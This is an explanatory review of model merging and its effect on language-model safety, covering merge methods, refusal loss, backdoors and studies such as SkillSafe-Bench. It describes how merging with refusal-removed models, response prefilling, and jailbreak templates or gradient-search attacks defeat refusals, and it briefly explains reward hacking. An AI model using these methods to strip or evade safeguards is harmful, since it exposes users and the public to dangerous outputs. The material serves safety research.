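# Safety Behavior of Merged Models, and Merging as an Attack or a Repair

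## Model merging and the safety properties at stake

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The networks are usually models that different people have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) from the same base model. For example, a version of an open language model that does mathematics well might be merged with another that writes code. The result is a single network of the same size, which takes no more compute to run than either original and usually needs no further training. Merging itself also takes little compute. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library that loads only the weights it needs at each step, so a merge can run on a laptop without a graphics processor.

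People usually merge models to combine their skills. But merging also affects the safety behavior that developers have trained into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon, and any harmful behavior an attacker has hidden there. An ordinary merge can remove a model's refusals or carry over hidden behavior from one of the source models. Researchers have used the same arithmetic to restore refusals and weaken hidden behavior.

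### The merging formula and the standard methods

The basic object is the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Subtract the weights of the base model, one by one, from the weights of a model fine-tuned from it, and the list of differences is the task vector τ. A merged model is the base model plus a weighted sum of task vectors:

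θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Here θ is a full set of weights, and each λ is a merge coefficient, the number that scales one task vector. The subtraction requires the models to share an architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

In an example network with two weights, the base model is (1.0, 2.0), and fine-tuning it separately produces model A, (1.4, 1.9), and model B, (0.8, 2.5). Subtracting the base weights gives task vectors of (0.4, −0.1) for A and (−0.2, 0.5) for B. With both merge coefficients at 0.5, the merged model's first weight is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 and its second is 2.0 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 2.2.

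*Plain averaging* takes the mean of each weight across the fine-tuned models. In this example it gives (1.1, 2.2), the same result as the formula when the coefficients are equal and sum to one. *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often yields a better model than the best single version.

*Task arithmetic* lets the coefficients take any value. With both set to 1, the example gives (1.2, 2.4). A negative coefficient subtracts a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed.

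*SLERP*, short for spherical linear interpolation, blends two models along an arc. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes a recipe that scales each block of weights to length one, moves a fraction t of the way along the arc between the two models, and then restores the original length. A straight-line average would shorten the vectors. For example, averaging two vectors of length one at right angles gives a vector of length 0.71.

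*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) is a method for merging task vectors that conflict. It trims each task vector to its largest entries, chooses for each weight the sign with the greater total magnitude across the trimmed vectors, and averages only the entries with that sign. In the example, keeping the larger entry of each vector leaves (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.5), so the merged model is (1.4, 2.5).

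*DARE* randomly drops entries from task vectors before another method combines them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, drop each entry with probability p and multiply the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change the same. They could often drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little effect on performance, but the method failed on models whose weights were much further from the base than is usual after fine-tuning.

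The choice of merging method matters for safety because it determines how much of each model's weight changes the merged model keeps. Model A's first weight changed by 0.4. Plain averaging leaves a net change of 0.1, while TIES keeps the full 0.4. If a refusal or a hidden flaw depended on that weight, the two merged models would behave differently.

### Why averaging works at all

Training lowers a network's loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are on some set of data. Averaging the weights of two networks with low loss doesn't necessarily produce another network with low loss, and for networks trained separately it usually doesn't. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and tested the networks on the straight line between them. For one architecture,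 on a task with ten classes, the error in the middle of the line reached 90%, the same as random guessing. They also found simple curves between the same pairs along which accuracy hardly changed.

Such a route is a low-loss path, a line or curve through weight space along which a network keeps performing well. The loss barrier measures how far a straight line is from being one. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) defines it as the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. If the endpoints have losses of 0.20 and 0.24 and the highest loss between them is 0.30, the barrier is 0.08. Some other papers, including *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), subtract the loss of the worse endpoint instead, which gives 0.06. Barrier heights from different papers should therefore be compared with some care.

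Separately trained networks are hard to merge partly because reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes. Two networks may therefore have learned much the same function with their units in different orders, and averaging them combines unrelated units. Crisostomi explains that models fine-tuned from one base avoid much of this problem because pre-training has already fixed which unit does what.

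Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights also stay close together in weight space. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two such image classifiers, but clear barriers between two trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. On one set of photographs, the fine-tuned pair were 193 units apart, and the pair trained from random weights were 815 units apart.

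Distance matters because of a bound that Song and Zheng give. If the slope of the loss never changes faster than a constant L, then

loss(midpoint) − average endpoint loss ≤ (L/8) × (distance between the models)²

For the same L, the bound is sixteen times as loose for a pair four times as far apart. It is only an upper limit and does not show how L behaves in a large language model. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) similarly cautions that the long training history shared by fine-tuned models makes straight-line averaging plausible but does not guarantee it for any given pair.

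"Without loss of accuracy" is roughly right for merges of two models, but less so as more models are added. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors for image classification and kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialists; with eight task vectors they kept 91.2%. Yadav and colleagues found a larger loss with T5-Large, a text model. The specialists averaged 88.8% on their own tasks, while simply averaging their weights gave a model that scored 59.6%. Merging them with TIES instead raised the score to 74.4% without any tuning of its settings.

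Public models are less controlled than specialists made for an experiment. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected twelve published fine-tuned versions of each of four language models and merged random subsets. With task arithmetic, merged pairs scored about the same as the base model across sixteen benchmarks, and merges of all twelve scored about one percentage point higher. Two other, more elaborate methods lost accuracy as more models were merged. These methods also moved the weights furthest from the base model's.

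### Refusals, backdoors and how researchers count them

A refusal is a response in which a model declines a harmful request. An aligned model is one its developer has trained to refuse such requests and otherwise follow the developer's safety aims. A refusal-removed model, often labeled "uncensored", is a published model whose makers have deliberately removed its refusals. The two can share a base model, which makes it mathematically possible to merge them.

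A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so the backdoor is hard to notice.

Clean accuracy is a backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. For example, a classifier might have a clean accuracy of 93% and assign 970 of 1,000 triggered images to the attacker's chosen class, which is an attack success rate of 97%. Work on refusals also uses "attack success rate" for the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully.

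Classifiers can be scored by comparing labels, but refusals are free text, so someone has to decide what counts as one. The crudest automated judge searches for stock apologies, so it miscounts a response that apologizes and then complies as a refusal. A better judge is a second model, either a classifier trained for the job or a chat model with written instructions, that labels each response in light of the request. Ilharco and colleagues used this approach to measure toxicity, scoring a thousand GPT-2 outputs with a classifier called Detoxify.

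Two judges can disagree about the same model, so rates from different studies are not always comparable. Refusal rate and attack success rate also don't have to add up to 100%, because a damaged merged model may answer a harmful request with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a useful answer.

### What low loss leaves undetermined

Loss is measured on a particular dataset. If that dataset consists of exam questions and coding problems, the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to a request for a poison or a prompt containing a backdoor trigger. A low-loss path through weight space therefore guarantees low loss only on ordinary inputs, and two networks on it can have the same loss but respond quite differently to other inputs.

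Networks with equal loss can give different outputs, even on ordinary inputs. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of a network at one end of a low-loss curve with those of a network partway along it. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, the pair performed as well as a pair of independently trained networks, which could only happen if the two made different mistakes.

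One experiment suggests that merged language models can differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests, even when the loss barriers between the original models stay low. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3.5, an open language model, on five subjects, one of them safety, and merged the five in several ways. The average loss barrier between pairs of the fine-tuned models stayed below 0.35 however long they trained. But when each model had trained for three times its best length, the refusal rate of the merged 4-billion-parameter models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, ranged from 17% with plain averaging to 68.5% with TIES.

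This evidence is imperfect because accuracy also differed between the methods, and a TIES merge does not lie on the straight lines where the barriers were low. But models merged by plain averaging refused no more than 24%, even at the shorter training lengths, where they did best on the other subjects, while TIES merges refused at least 51%. Another method, which adds a model only if doing so improves a held-out score, never produced a refusal rate above 23%. Kozodoi and colleagues suspect that selecting on accuracy can exclude the safety-trained model from the merge entirely.

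Merging can be dangerous because people choose merge coefficients by checking scores on ordinary tasks, and a merged model that has lost its refusals or picked up a backdoor can still score well. Merging can also help defenders for the same reason. If many sets of weights perform about equally well on ordinary inputs, a defender can look among them for one that refuses more, or one in which a trigger no longer works, without losing much accuracy.

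### Reward models, policies and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, and a reward model scores its responses. The reward model is usually trained on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers, the policy drifts toward padding. The usual way to limit reward hacking is a KL penalty, named for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Training then maximizes the average of r − β log(π/π₀), where r is the reward for a response, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response has become twenty times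 as likely, its penalty is about 3β, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The penalty applies even to changes that are real improvements, so a large β gives up gains, while a small one leaves room for hacking. Reward models and policies are also neural networks, so the merging formula applies to them when several come from the same base model.

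## What happens to refusals in an ordinary merge

When people merge an aligned model with a specialist model that refuses less often, the merged model's refusal rate is usually between the two models' rates. It can also fall below both, particularly if they choose the merge coefficients for accuracy alone.

### One unsafe parent

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), appears to be the first study of the question. They merged two pairs of models, each consisting of an aligned general-purpose model and a specialist. They paired Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2, which specializes in science and mathematics, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM, which specializes in biomedicine.

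Each model answered 1,733 unsafe prompts, and another model, Llama Guard 2, labeled every response safe or unsafe. A model's alignment score is the percentage of its responses labeled safe. Mistral scored 91.5 and MAmmoTH 64.8, and their TIES merge scored 72.7. Llama scored 97.9 and OpenBioLLM 48.3, and their TIES merge scored 89.3. Each merged model was more accurate than both of its parents in the specialist parent's field.

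The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", overstates these results. The Mistral merge kept about 30% of the aligned parent's lead over the specialist, and the Llama merge kept about 83%, whereas a spoiled merge would score about as low as the specialist. OpenBioLLM was the less safe of the two specialists, but its merge was the safer one, so at least in these two pairs, a specialist's own score was a poor guide to how much it reduced the merged model's safety.

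The subtitle better describes some merges of more than two models. Hammoud and colleagues merged Mistral and MAmmoTH with a third model, WizardMath, which scored 80.0. When they chose the coefficients using only questions from the specialists' fields, the TIES merge scored 49.1, far below MAmmoTH's 65.0. They also tested mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, a seven-model merge that a user had published on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It scored 53.0, while its parents scored between 61.8 and 93.0, with three above 91. People had downloaded it more than 3,000 times by June 2024.

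A merged model's refusal rate can fall outside the range of its parents' rates, even if each merged weight lies between the parents' weights, because a network's responses don't change in proportion to its weights.

### Fitting the coefficients to refusals

The remedy that Hammoud and colleagues propose is to treat refusal as one more skill for the merge to keep. It has three steps:

1. An uncensored model writes harmful questions. All the parents answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The procedure keeps one refusal for each question and drops any question that no parent refuses.
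2. Each specialist writes questions in its own field and answers them.
3. A search program tries many sets of merge coefficients, builds a merged model from each, and checks how well that model reproduces both kinds of answer. It then tries new sets close to the best one so far.

They used 1,000 refusals and 1,000 specialist answers. The search looks for the coefficients that give the lowest value of

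loss on refusals + 0.3 × loss on specialist answers

The search adjusts only the coefficients and a few settings of the merging method, such as how much TIES trims. One run took about 45 minutes on four data-center GPUs.

Hammoud and colleagues also ran the search on the specialist answers alone to see what the refusals contributed. For comparison, they tried a fixed grid of coefficients and kept the most accurate merge. The table gives the alignment scores for TIES and SLERP. DARE-TIES, which applies DARE's random dropping before TIES, scored within one point of TIES every time.

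| Basis for the coefficients | Mistral pair, TIES | Mistral pair, SLERP | Llama pair, TIES | Llama pair, SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search for accuracy | 72.7 | 75.1 | 89.3 | 82.3 |
| Specialist answers only | 61.6 | 71.9 | 79.8 | 86.0 |
| Specialist answers and refusals | 78.1 | 77.6 | 96.0 | 90.7 |

With TIES, fitting to specialist answers alone lowered alignment by about ten points in both pairs, and the Mistral merge ended up less safe than MAmmoTH. Fitting to refusals as well raised alignment well above the grid search's level, with little loss of accuracy. The Llama merge scored 73.6% on biomedical questions, compared with 74.1% for the grid search, and the Mistral merge became slightly more accurate.

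Part of the damage came from the synthetic questions. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced them with real benchmark questions for the Llama pair, the alignment score from fitting to the specialist's field alone rose from 79.8 to 89.7, about the same as the grid search's score. The full remedy's score barely changed, going from 96.0 to 96.2.

The alignment score also depends on the balance between the two losses. Raising the weight on specialist answers from 0.3 to 1 cut the score to 88.9 and did not improve accuracy.

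The remedy needs at least one parent model that refuses, because it has no other source of refusals. Llama Guard 2 selected the refusals for the search and also scored the finished models, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

### When refusals crowd out a finer skill

A merged model can also keep its refusals but lose another skill that matters for safety. In July 2026, in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. They trained one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They then merged the two with equal weights, using four standard methods.

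| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks but graded at most 12.9% of prompts correctly. Guessing among four equally common levels would score 25%, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade. They also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model. These merges would look successful if they were evaluated only on how many jailbreaks they refused.

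Choudhary and colleagues explain the result by the size of the task vectors. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector. TIES selects by magnitude, which favors the longer vector, and the refusal vector determined the sign in 73.5% of sign conflicts. The two vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they weren't simply canceling each other out. The refusal vector was probably longer partly because the refusing model was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000.

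They tested this account by retraining the refusing model on 9,000 examples and merging again. With DARE-TIES, correct grading rose from 0.8% to 20.0% and refusals fell from 85.3% to 29.2%, as the account predicts, but with the other three methods correct grading stayed at or below 10.5%. The retrained model also refused less often than the original before merging, at 77.0%, so the test changed two things at once.

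The result of plain averaging is harder to explain by vector size, because averaging halves both vectors regardless of length. The grading skill may be lost at half strength, whatever it is merged with. Rescaling the two vectors to the same length before merging would test the size explanation more directly, but Choudhary and colleagues leave that to future work. Their result also comes from one small model and one pair of skills.

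### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Merging seems much less likely to weaken refusals when all the parents are already aligned. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each version learned from a different set of human or AI preferences between answers, chosen for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or two of these. They merged each model's five versions using twelve existing methods and their own, RESM. They also trained single models on all the data, mixed in three ways.

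RESM breaks each layer's task vector into separate directions, drops the weaker ones and reduces the overlap between models. It had the best overall score on both model families. On Llama, its average relative gain over the original model was 15.0%, compared with 10.2% for the best data mixture.

The harmlessness part of that score averages two tests. Salad-Bench measures how safely a model answers harmful requests, and OR-Bench measures whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. RESM raised Llama's average from 59.1 to 79.6, but the whole gain came from OR-Bench, where the score rose from 27.0 to 69.3. The Salad-Bench score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9. The main change was therefore that the merged model refused fewer harmless requests. On Mistral, both scores rose, from 78.1 to 84.3 on Salad-Bench and from 74.7 to 80.3 on OR-Bench, while honesty fell slightly.

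All thirteen ways of merging the five Llama versions produced Salad-Bench scores between 88.0 and 92.2, a far narrower range than in the merges with unaligned specialists. The five versions scored between 89.8 and 92.4 before merging, so none had much unsafe behavior to pass on.

### Merging across languages

Most safety training uses English examples, and models often answer harmful requests more readily in other languages. Merging can help extend safety training to those languages. In an earlier paper also titled *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23, a multilingual model not optimized for safety. They trained one version on general data and another on safety data, both in six languages, and merged the two. For comparison, they trained a single model on a mixture with 15% safety data.

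The table shows how much each model reduced harmful responses relative to Aya 23. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, while preference training shows it a better and a worse answer to each prompt.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| General parent | 41.4% | 39.2% |
| Safety parent | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Trained on the mixture | 56.6% | 54.7% |
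| Plain averaging | 49.1% | 48.6% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| TIES | 45.2% | 65.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1% | 55.9% |

Merging therefore improved safety only compared with mixing the data. Three of the four merges were safer than the mixture after preference training, but only SLERP was after supervised fine-tuning. All eight merged models fell between their parents in safety, below the safety-trained one.

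The safest merge, TIES after preference training, produced lower-quality answers than the model trained on the mixture. A judge preferred its answers to Aya 23's 63.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the mixture model. SLERP reached 78.0% but improved safety less. Some individual languages also had large safety losses that don't show in the six-language averages. Merging by plain averaging after preference training made English answers almost 25% less safe than the mixture model's.

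Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, studied Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which have less training data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions in each language raised its average rate of unsafe responses from 32.6% to 37.8%. They merged each of these models with a version trained on 2,000 English safety examples, which on its own gave unsafe responses 16.0% of the time in the same languages. Merging with task arithmetic lowered the average rate to 23.0%, and merging with TIES lowered it to 24.4%.

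Their own method reached 18.7%. It compares how much safety training and language training each changed a layer, relative to the other layers in the same model. The merged model takes the layer from the model where it changed clearly more, or averages the two versions if the changes are close.

The results for Qwen3 8B were weaker. The same method reduced unsafe responses from 32.3% to 21.5%, barely below the original model's 22.2%, and Korean accounted for most of the reduction. The rate in Swahili rose slightly, from 27.9% to 29.9%. The merge had no safety improvement to carry over in Swahili, because the model trained on English safety data was unsafe 31.4% of the time in that language, compared with 27.2% for the original.

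These rates also depend heavily on the judge. They come from Qwen3Guard, which agreed with human labels 85.5% of the time overall but only 70% in Swahili. For one Swahili version of Llama, Qwen3Guard rated 17.8% of responses unsafe, while Shin and Hwang's other judge rated 58.5% unsafe. The Swahili figures are therefore too uncertain to support firm conclusions. *BYOL* (2026), which covers adapting models to languages with little data, similarly describes merging as helpful for preserving English safety behavior but unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages on its own.

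### Separating conflicting updates

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary merges could be less safe than either parent. On HarmBench, the attack success rate was 54.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 46.0% for MetaMath, a mathematics specialist. Merging them gave 55.8% with task arithmetic and 62.0% with TIES. In response, the paper proposes deciding weight by weight which model's change to keep, a finer approach than adjusting the coefficients that scale whole task vectors.

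The name stands for three steps, locate, elect and disjoint:

- *Locate.* For each skill, the method scores every weight by multiplying it by the slope of the loss on examples of that skill. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero.
- *Elect.* It keeps the weights that score highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned model.
- *Disjoint.* It drops any weight that more than one skill has claimed, then adds what remains of each task vector to the base model.

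For example, suppose a network has three weights, with the first and second assigned to safety and the second and third to mathematics. The merged model takes the change to the first weight from the aligned model and the change to the third from the specialist. The second weight, which is assigned to both, stays at its base value.

On the Mistral pair, LED-Merging cut the attack success rate to 16.0%, compared with 63.0% without the method's last step. That step also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.9% to 50.3%. Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 50.2% alone, so on this test the safer merge gained almost nothing from the specialist. It kept some benefit on a test of harder problems, where it scored 14.2%, compared with 9.7% for the aligned model and 27.3% for the specialist.

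Merging reduced performance more for Llama 3. The aligned model and the mathematics specialist each solved about 80% of the GSM8K problems, but their LED merge solved 49.9%. Its attack success rate was 21.0%, almost the same as the aligned model's 21.5%. Merging with a code specialist worked better. That merge had an attack success rate of 14.8% and solved more programming problems than either parent on one of two tests.

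A merged model can also have a low attack success rate because merging damaged it. Ma and colleagues found that another method, Model Stock, produced some merged models that could no longer follow instructions, and they left out those models' safety scores. LED-Merging did less damage, but its models' loss of mathematical ability makes it hard to tell how much of the added safety comes from better refusals.

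### What decides whether refusals survive

The studies disagree about how much the merging method matters. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect on refusals depends on the added skill and on how well aligned the starting model is, and hardly at all on the method. But Kozodoi and colleagues found that refusal rates depended heavily on the method.

The papers may disagree because the refusals are in different places before the merge. *When Skills Meet Safety* starts from an aligned model and adds a specialist's task vector to it, so the refusals are already in the base model. Kozodoi and colleagues made safety one of five task vectors, so a merging method can trim it, dilute it or leave it out. In the LED-Merging experiments, the aligned model was also just one of the models being merged, and the methods again gave very different results. None of these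 papers tests this explanation directly. Hammoud and colleagues added task vectors to an aligned model, and their results fit the explanation only partly. Their three methods scored within 2.4 points of each other on the Mistral pair in the grid search, but SLERP trailed TIES by seven points on the Llama pair.

How reliably the parents refuse matters in either arrangement. Refusals held up well when Yang and colleagues merged models that all refused reliably. Most of the large losses involved a specialist that had lost many of its refusals or never had them. The relative size of the task vectors probably matters too, although the Gemma experiment only partly supports this.

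The coefficients are the easiest condition to control. Aakanksha and colleagues found that giving the safety-trained model more weight in a plain average made the merged model safer but worse at general tasks. Someone who chooses the coefficients by general-task performance alone will therefore tend to give the safety-trained model too little weight. Including refusals in the score, as Hammoud and colleagues did, corrects for this if at least one parent still refuses.

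## What standard refusal tests miss in merged models

The refusal rates described so far come from static tests, which give a model each harmful request on a fixed list once. In an adaptive test, the tester searches for prompts that get around the particular model's refusals, or adjusts prompts based on its responses. Two merged models can do equally well on a static test but differ widely on an adaptive one. In the main experiment on this question, much of the difference existed in the base models before merging.

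### Why refusals can be shallow

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training answered harmfully 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made each response begin with a short refusal. For Gemma-7B, the same change lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained versions of Llama and Gemma scored 0% and 2.1%, so a model that has learned little more than how to open a refusal can look about as safe as a fully trained one.

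The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of the first token. For example, if that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001 and the probability of the rest stays at 0.9, the harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely. But if a prompt gets the model to produce the first token, the rest still follows with probability 0.9. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when its response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained it further on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which cut the rate to 2.8%. The extra training also cut the success rate of a gradient-search attack on the same instructions from 36.5% to 18.4%, which suggests that the original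 model was vulnerable partly because its refusals depended on the first few tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training mostly affects the opening of a response. If a model gives the correct next token probability p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.9 when p is 0.1 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training predicts the rest of it fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it little. Their proof assumes that these predictions become almost certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities were closer to 0.5, so the real effect is probably weaker than in the proof. They also argue that a response can turn harmful long after a refusal has begun, so how deep safety training reaches into a response is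 only part of the problem.

A static test usually records one response per request, so it doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. For each request, they explored up to two of the most likely next tokens at each of eight steps, had another model label the continuations, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B all had an attack success rate of 0% on 100 plain requests, but the estimated probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral, 0.004 for Qwen and 0.002 for Llama.

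Qwen and Llama scored almost the same even on this finer measurement. A large gap appeared when Kapoor and colleagues put the requests into 18 standard jailbreak templates. Under the most effective template, the probability rose to 0.907 for Qwen and 0.144 for Llama.

### How SkillSafe-Bench tests merged models

Ma and colleagues introduced SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark that compares static and adaptive tests on merged models, in *When Skills Meet Safety* (August 2026). They used the same three models as bases, all already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To each base they added the task vector of one of two donors, either a mathematics model they had fine-tuned themselves or a public model with its refusal behavior removed. They used four merging methods (task arithmetic, linear merging, TIES and DARE-TIES) and five merge coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0. Every combination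 together made 120 merged models.

Each merged model responded to 400 requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Of these, 200 are self-contained, 100 come with background text, and 100 ask for copyrighted material.

Two judges, HarmBench's own classifier and Llama Guard 3, scored every response, and an attack counted as successful only if both labeled the response unsafe. Ma and colleagues checked this rule by labeling 100 responses by hand. The rule's results matched their labels 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). HarmBench's classifier alone had a higher kappa, 0.78, while Llama Guard flagged too many responses and had a kappa of only 0.42. Requiring both judges to agree was therefore slightly less accurate than using HarmBench's classifier alone, but the main contrast between Qwen and Llama was the same either way.

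### Results with plain requests

The table gives the attack success rate on the 400 plain requests, averaged over the four merging methods. The numbers in the column headings are merge coefficients.

| Base model | Unmerged | Math, 0.2 | Math, 0.6 | Math, 1.0 | Refusal-removed, 0.2 | Refusal-removed, 0.6 | Refusal-removed, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 17% | 9% | 11% | 26% | 47% | 61% |
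| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 8% | 7% | 8% | 19% | 30% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51% | 65% | 65% | 51% | 60% | 64% |

The merging method made little difference. For any base, donor and coefficient, the four methods' rates differed by at most 3.5 percentage points, whereas switching the donor at full strength changed Qwen's rate by 50 points. But each of these merges added only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve. The method could matter more when people merge several specialist models at once.

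The mathematics donor appeared to make Qwen and Llama safer, although nothing in its training concerned refusals. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to judge error on the copyright requests. HarmBench normally scores these with a program that checks whether the response reproduces the protected text, but SkillSafe-Bench used the two judges instead. In a sample of 50 requests, 13 of them about copyright, the judges marked 21% of the copyright responses from the unmerged models and their mathematics merges as violations, while HarmBench's program found none.

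Merging either donor into Mistral made it less safe, and at full strength the harmless donor did as much damage as the one with its refusals removed. Ma and colleagues suggest that almost any merge erodes refusals that were already weak. Mistral was the only weakly aligned base they tested, so this explanation is plausible but not well established.

### Results under attack

Attacks take much longer to run than static tests, so Ma and colleagues tried them on only some of the merged models, with a random sample of 50 of the 400 requests. The first attack was a gradient search, which uses a model's weights to look for added text that makes it comply. It raised the success rate on unmerged Qwen from 24% to 48%. Qwen's mathematics merges had rates of 10% to 24% on the plain requests and 28% to 38% under attack. For Llama's mathematics merges, the rates were 4% to 8% on the plain requests and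 6% to 12% under attack. Mistral's rates hardly changed on average, but they were already above 50% for every merge.

Small samples make individual figures uncertain. One Qwen merge had a rate of 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 42%. Comparing the plain and attacked versions of the same requests is more reliable. For that merge, eight requests that had been safe became successful attacks and none changed in the other direction, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). Leaving out the copyright requests widened the average gap for Qwen's mathematics merges from 17 points to 25, so judge error on those requests doesn't explain the result.

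A template attack, which rewords each request in several standard ways, showed a larger gap between the two base models. It succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests against Qwen's mathematics merges and on 22% to 24% against Llama's. A third attack, in which another language model wrote and revised the prompts, was weaker but also succeeded more often on Qwen (16%) than on Llama (8%).

The template attack is only loosely adaptive, because it uses the same six wordings for every model and keeps the response that looks least like a refusal. One wording alone succeeded 74% of the time against a Qwen mathematics merge. A static test that included this wording would have exposed the weakness, so the original test missed it largely because it used only plain requests.

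### Weaknesses that come from the base model

Ma and colleagues' results mostly suggest that the merged models inherited their weaknesses. This explanation is simpler than their original idea, that merging might wear away the deeper part of a model's safety training and leave the opening refusals intact. They added three more bases, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4-mini, and merged each with the same kinds of donor at a coefficient of 0.6. The table compares plain requests with the template attack for these bases and the smaller Qwen.

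| Base model | Unmerged, plain | Unmerged, templates | Math merge, plain | Math merge, templates | Refusal-removed merge, plain | Refusal-removed merge, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% | 46% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% | 28% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% | 14% | 58% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% | 42% | 72% |

The clearest case is Gemma, which complied least often with plain requests of all six base models, but templates worked against it 64% of the time before merging and 60% afterward. The smaller Qwen was also slightly more vulnerable before merging with the mathematics model than after.

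Merging may have made the larger Qwen somewhat weaker, since its template rate rose from 54% to 70%. That is eight more requests out of 50, so the rise could be partly chance. Merging clearly weakened Phi-4-mini when the donor was the refusal-removed model, raising the template rate from 16% to 72%. A static test would have given some warning of this, because the rate on plain requests also rose, from 12% to 42%.

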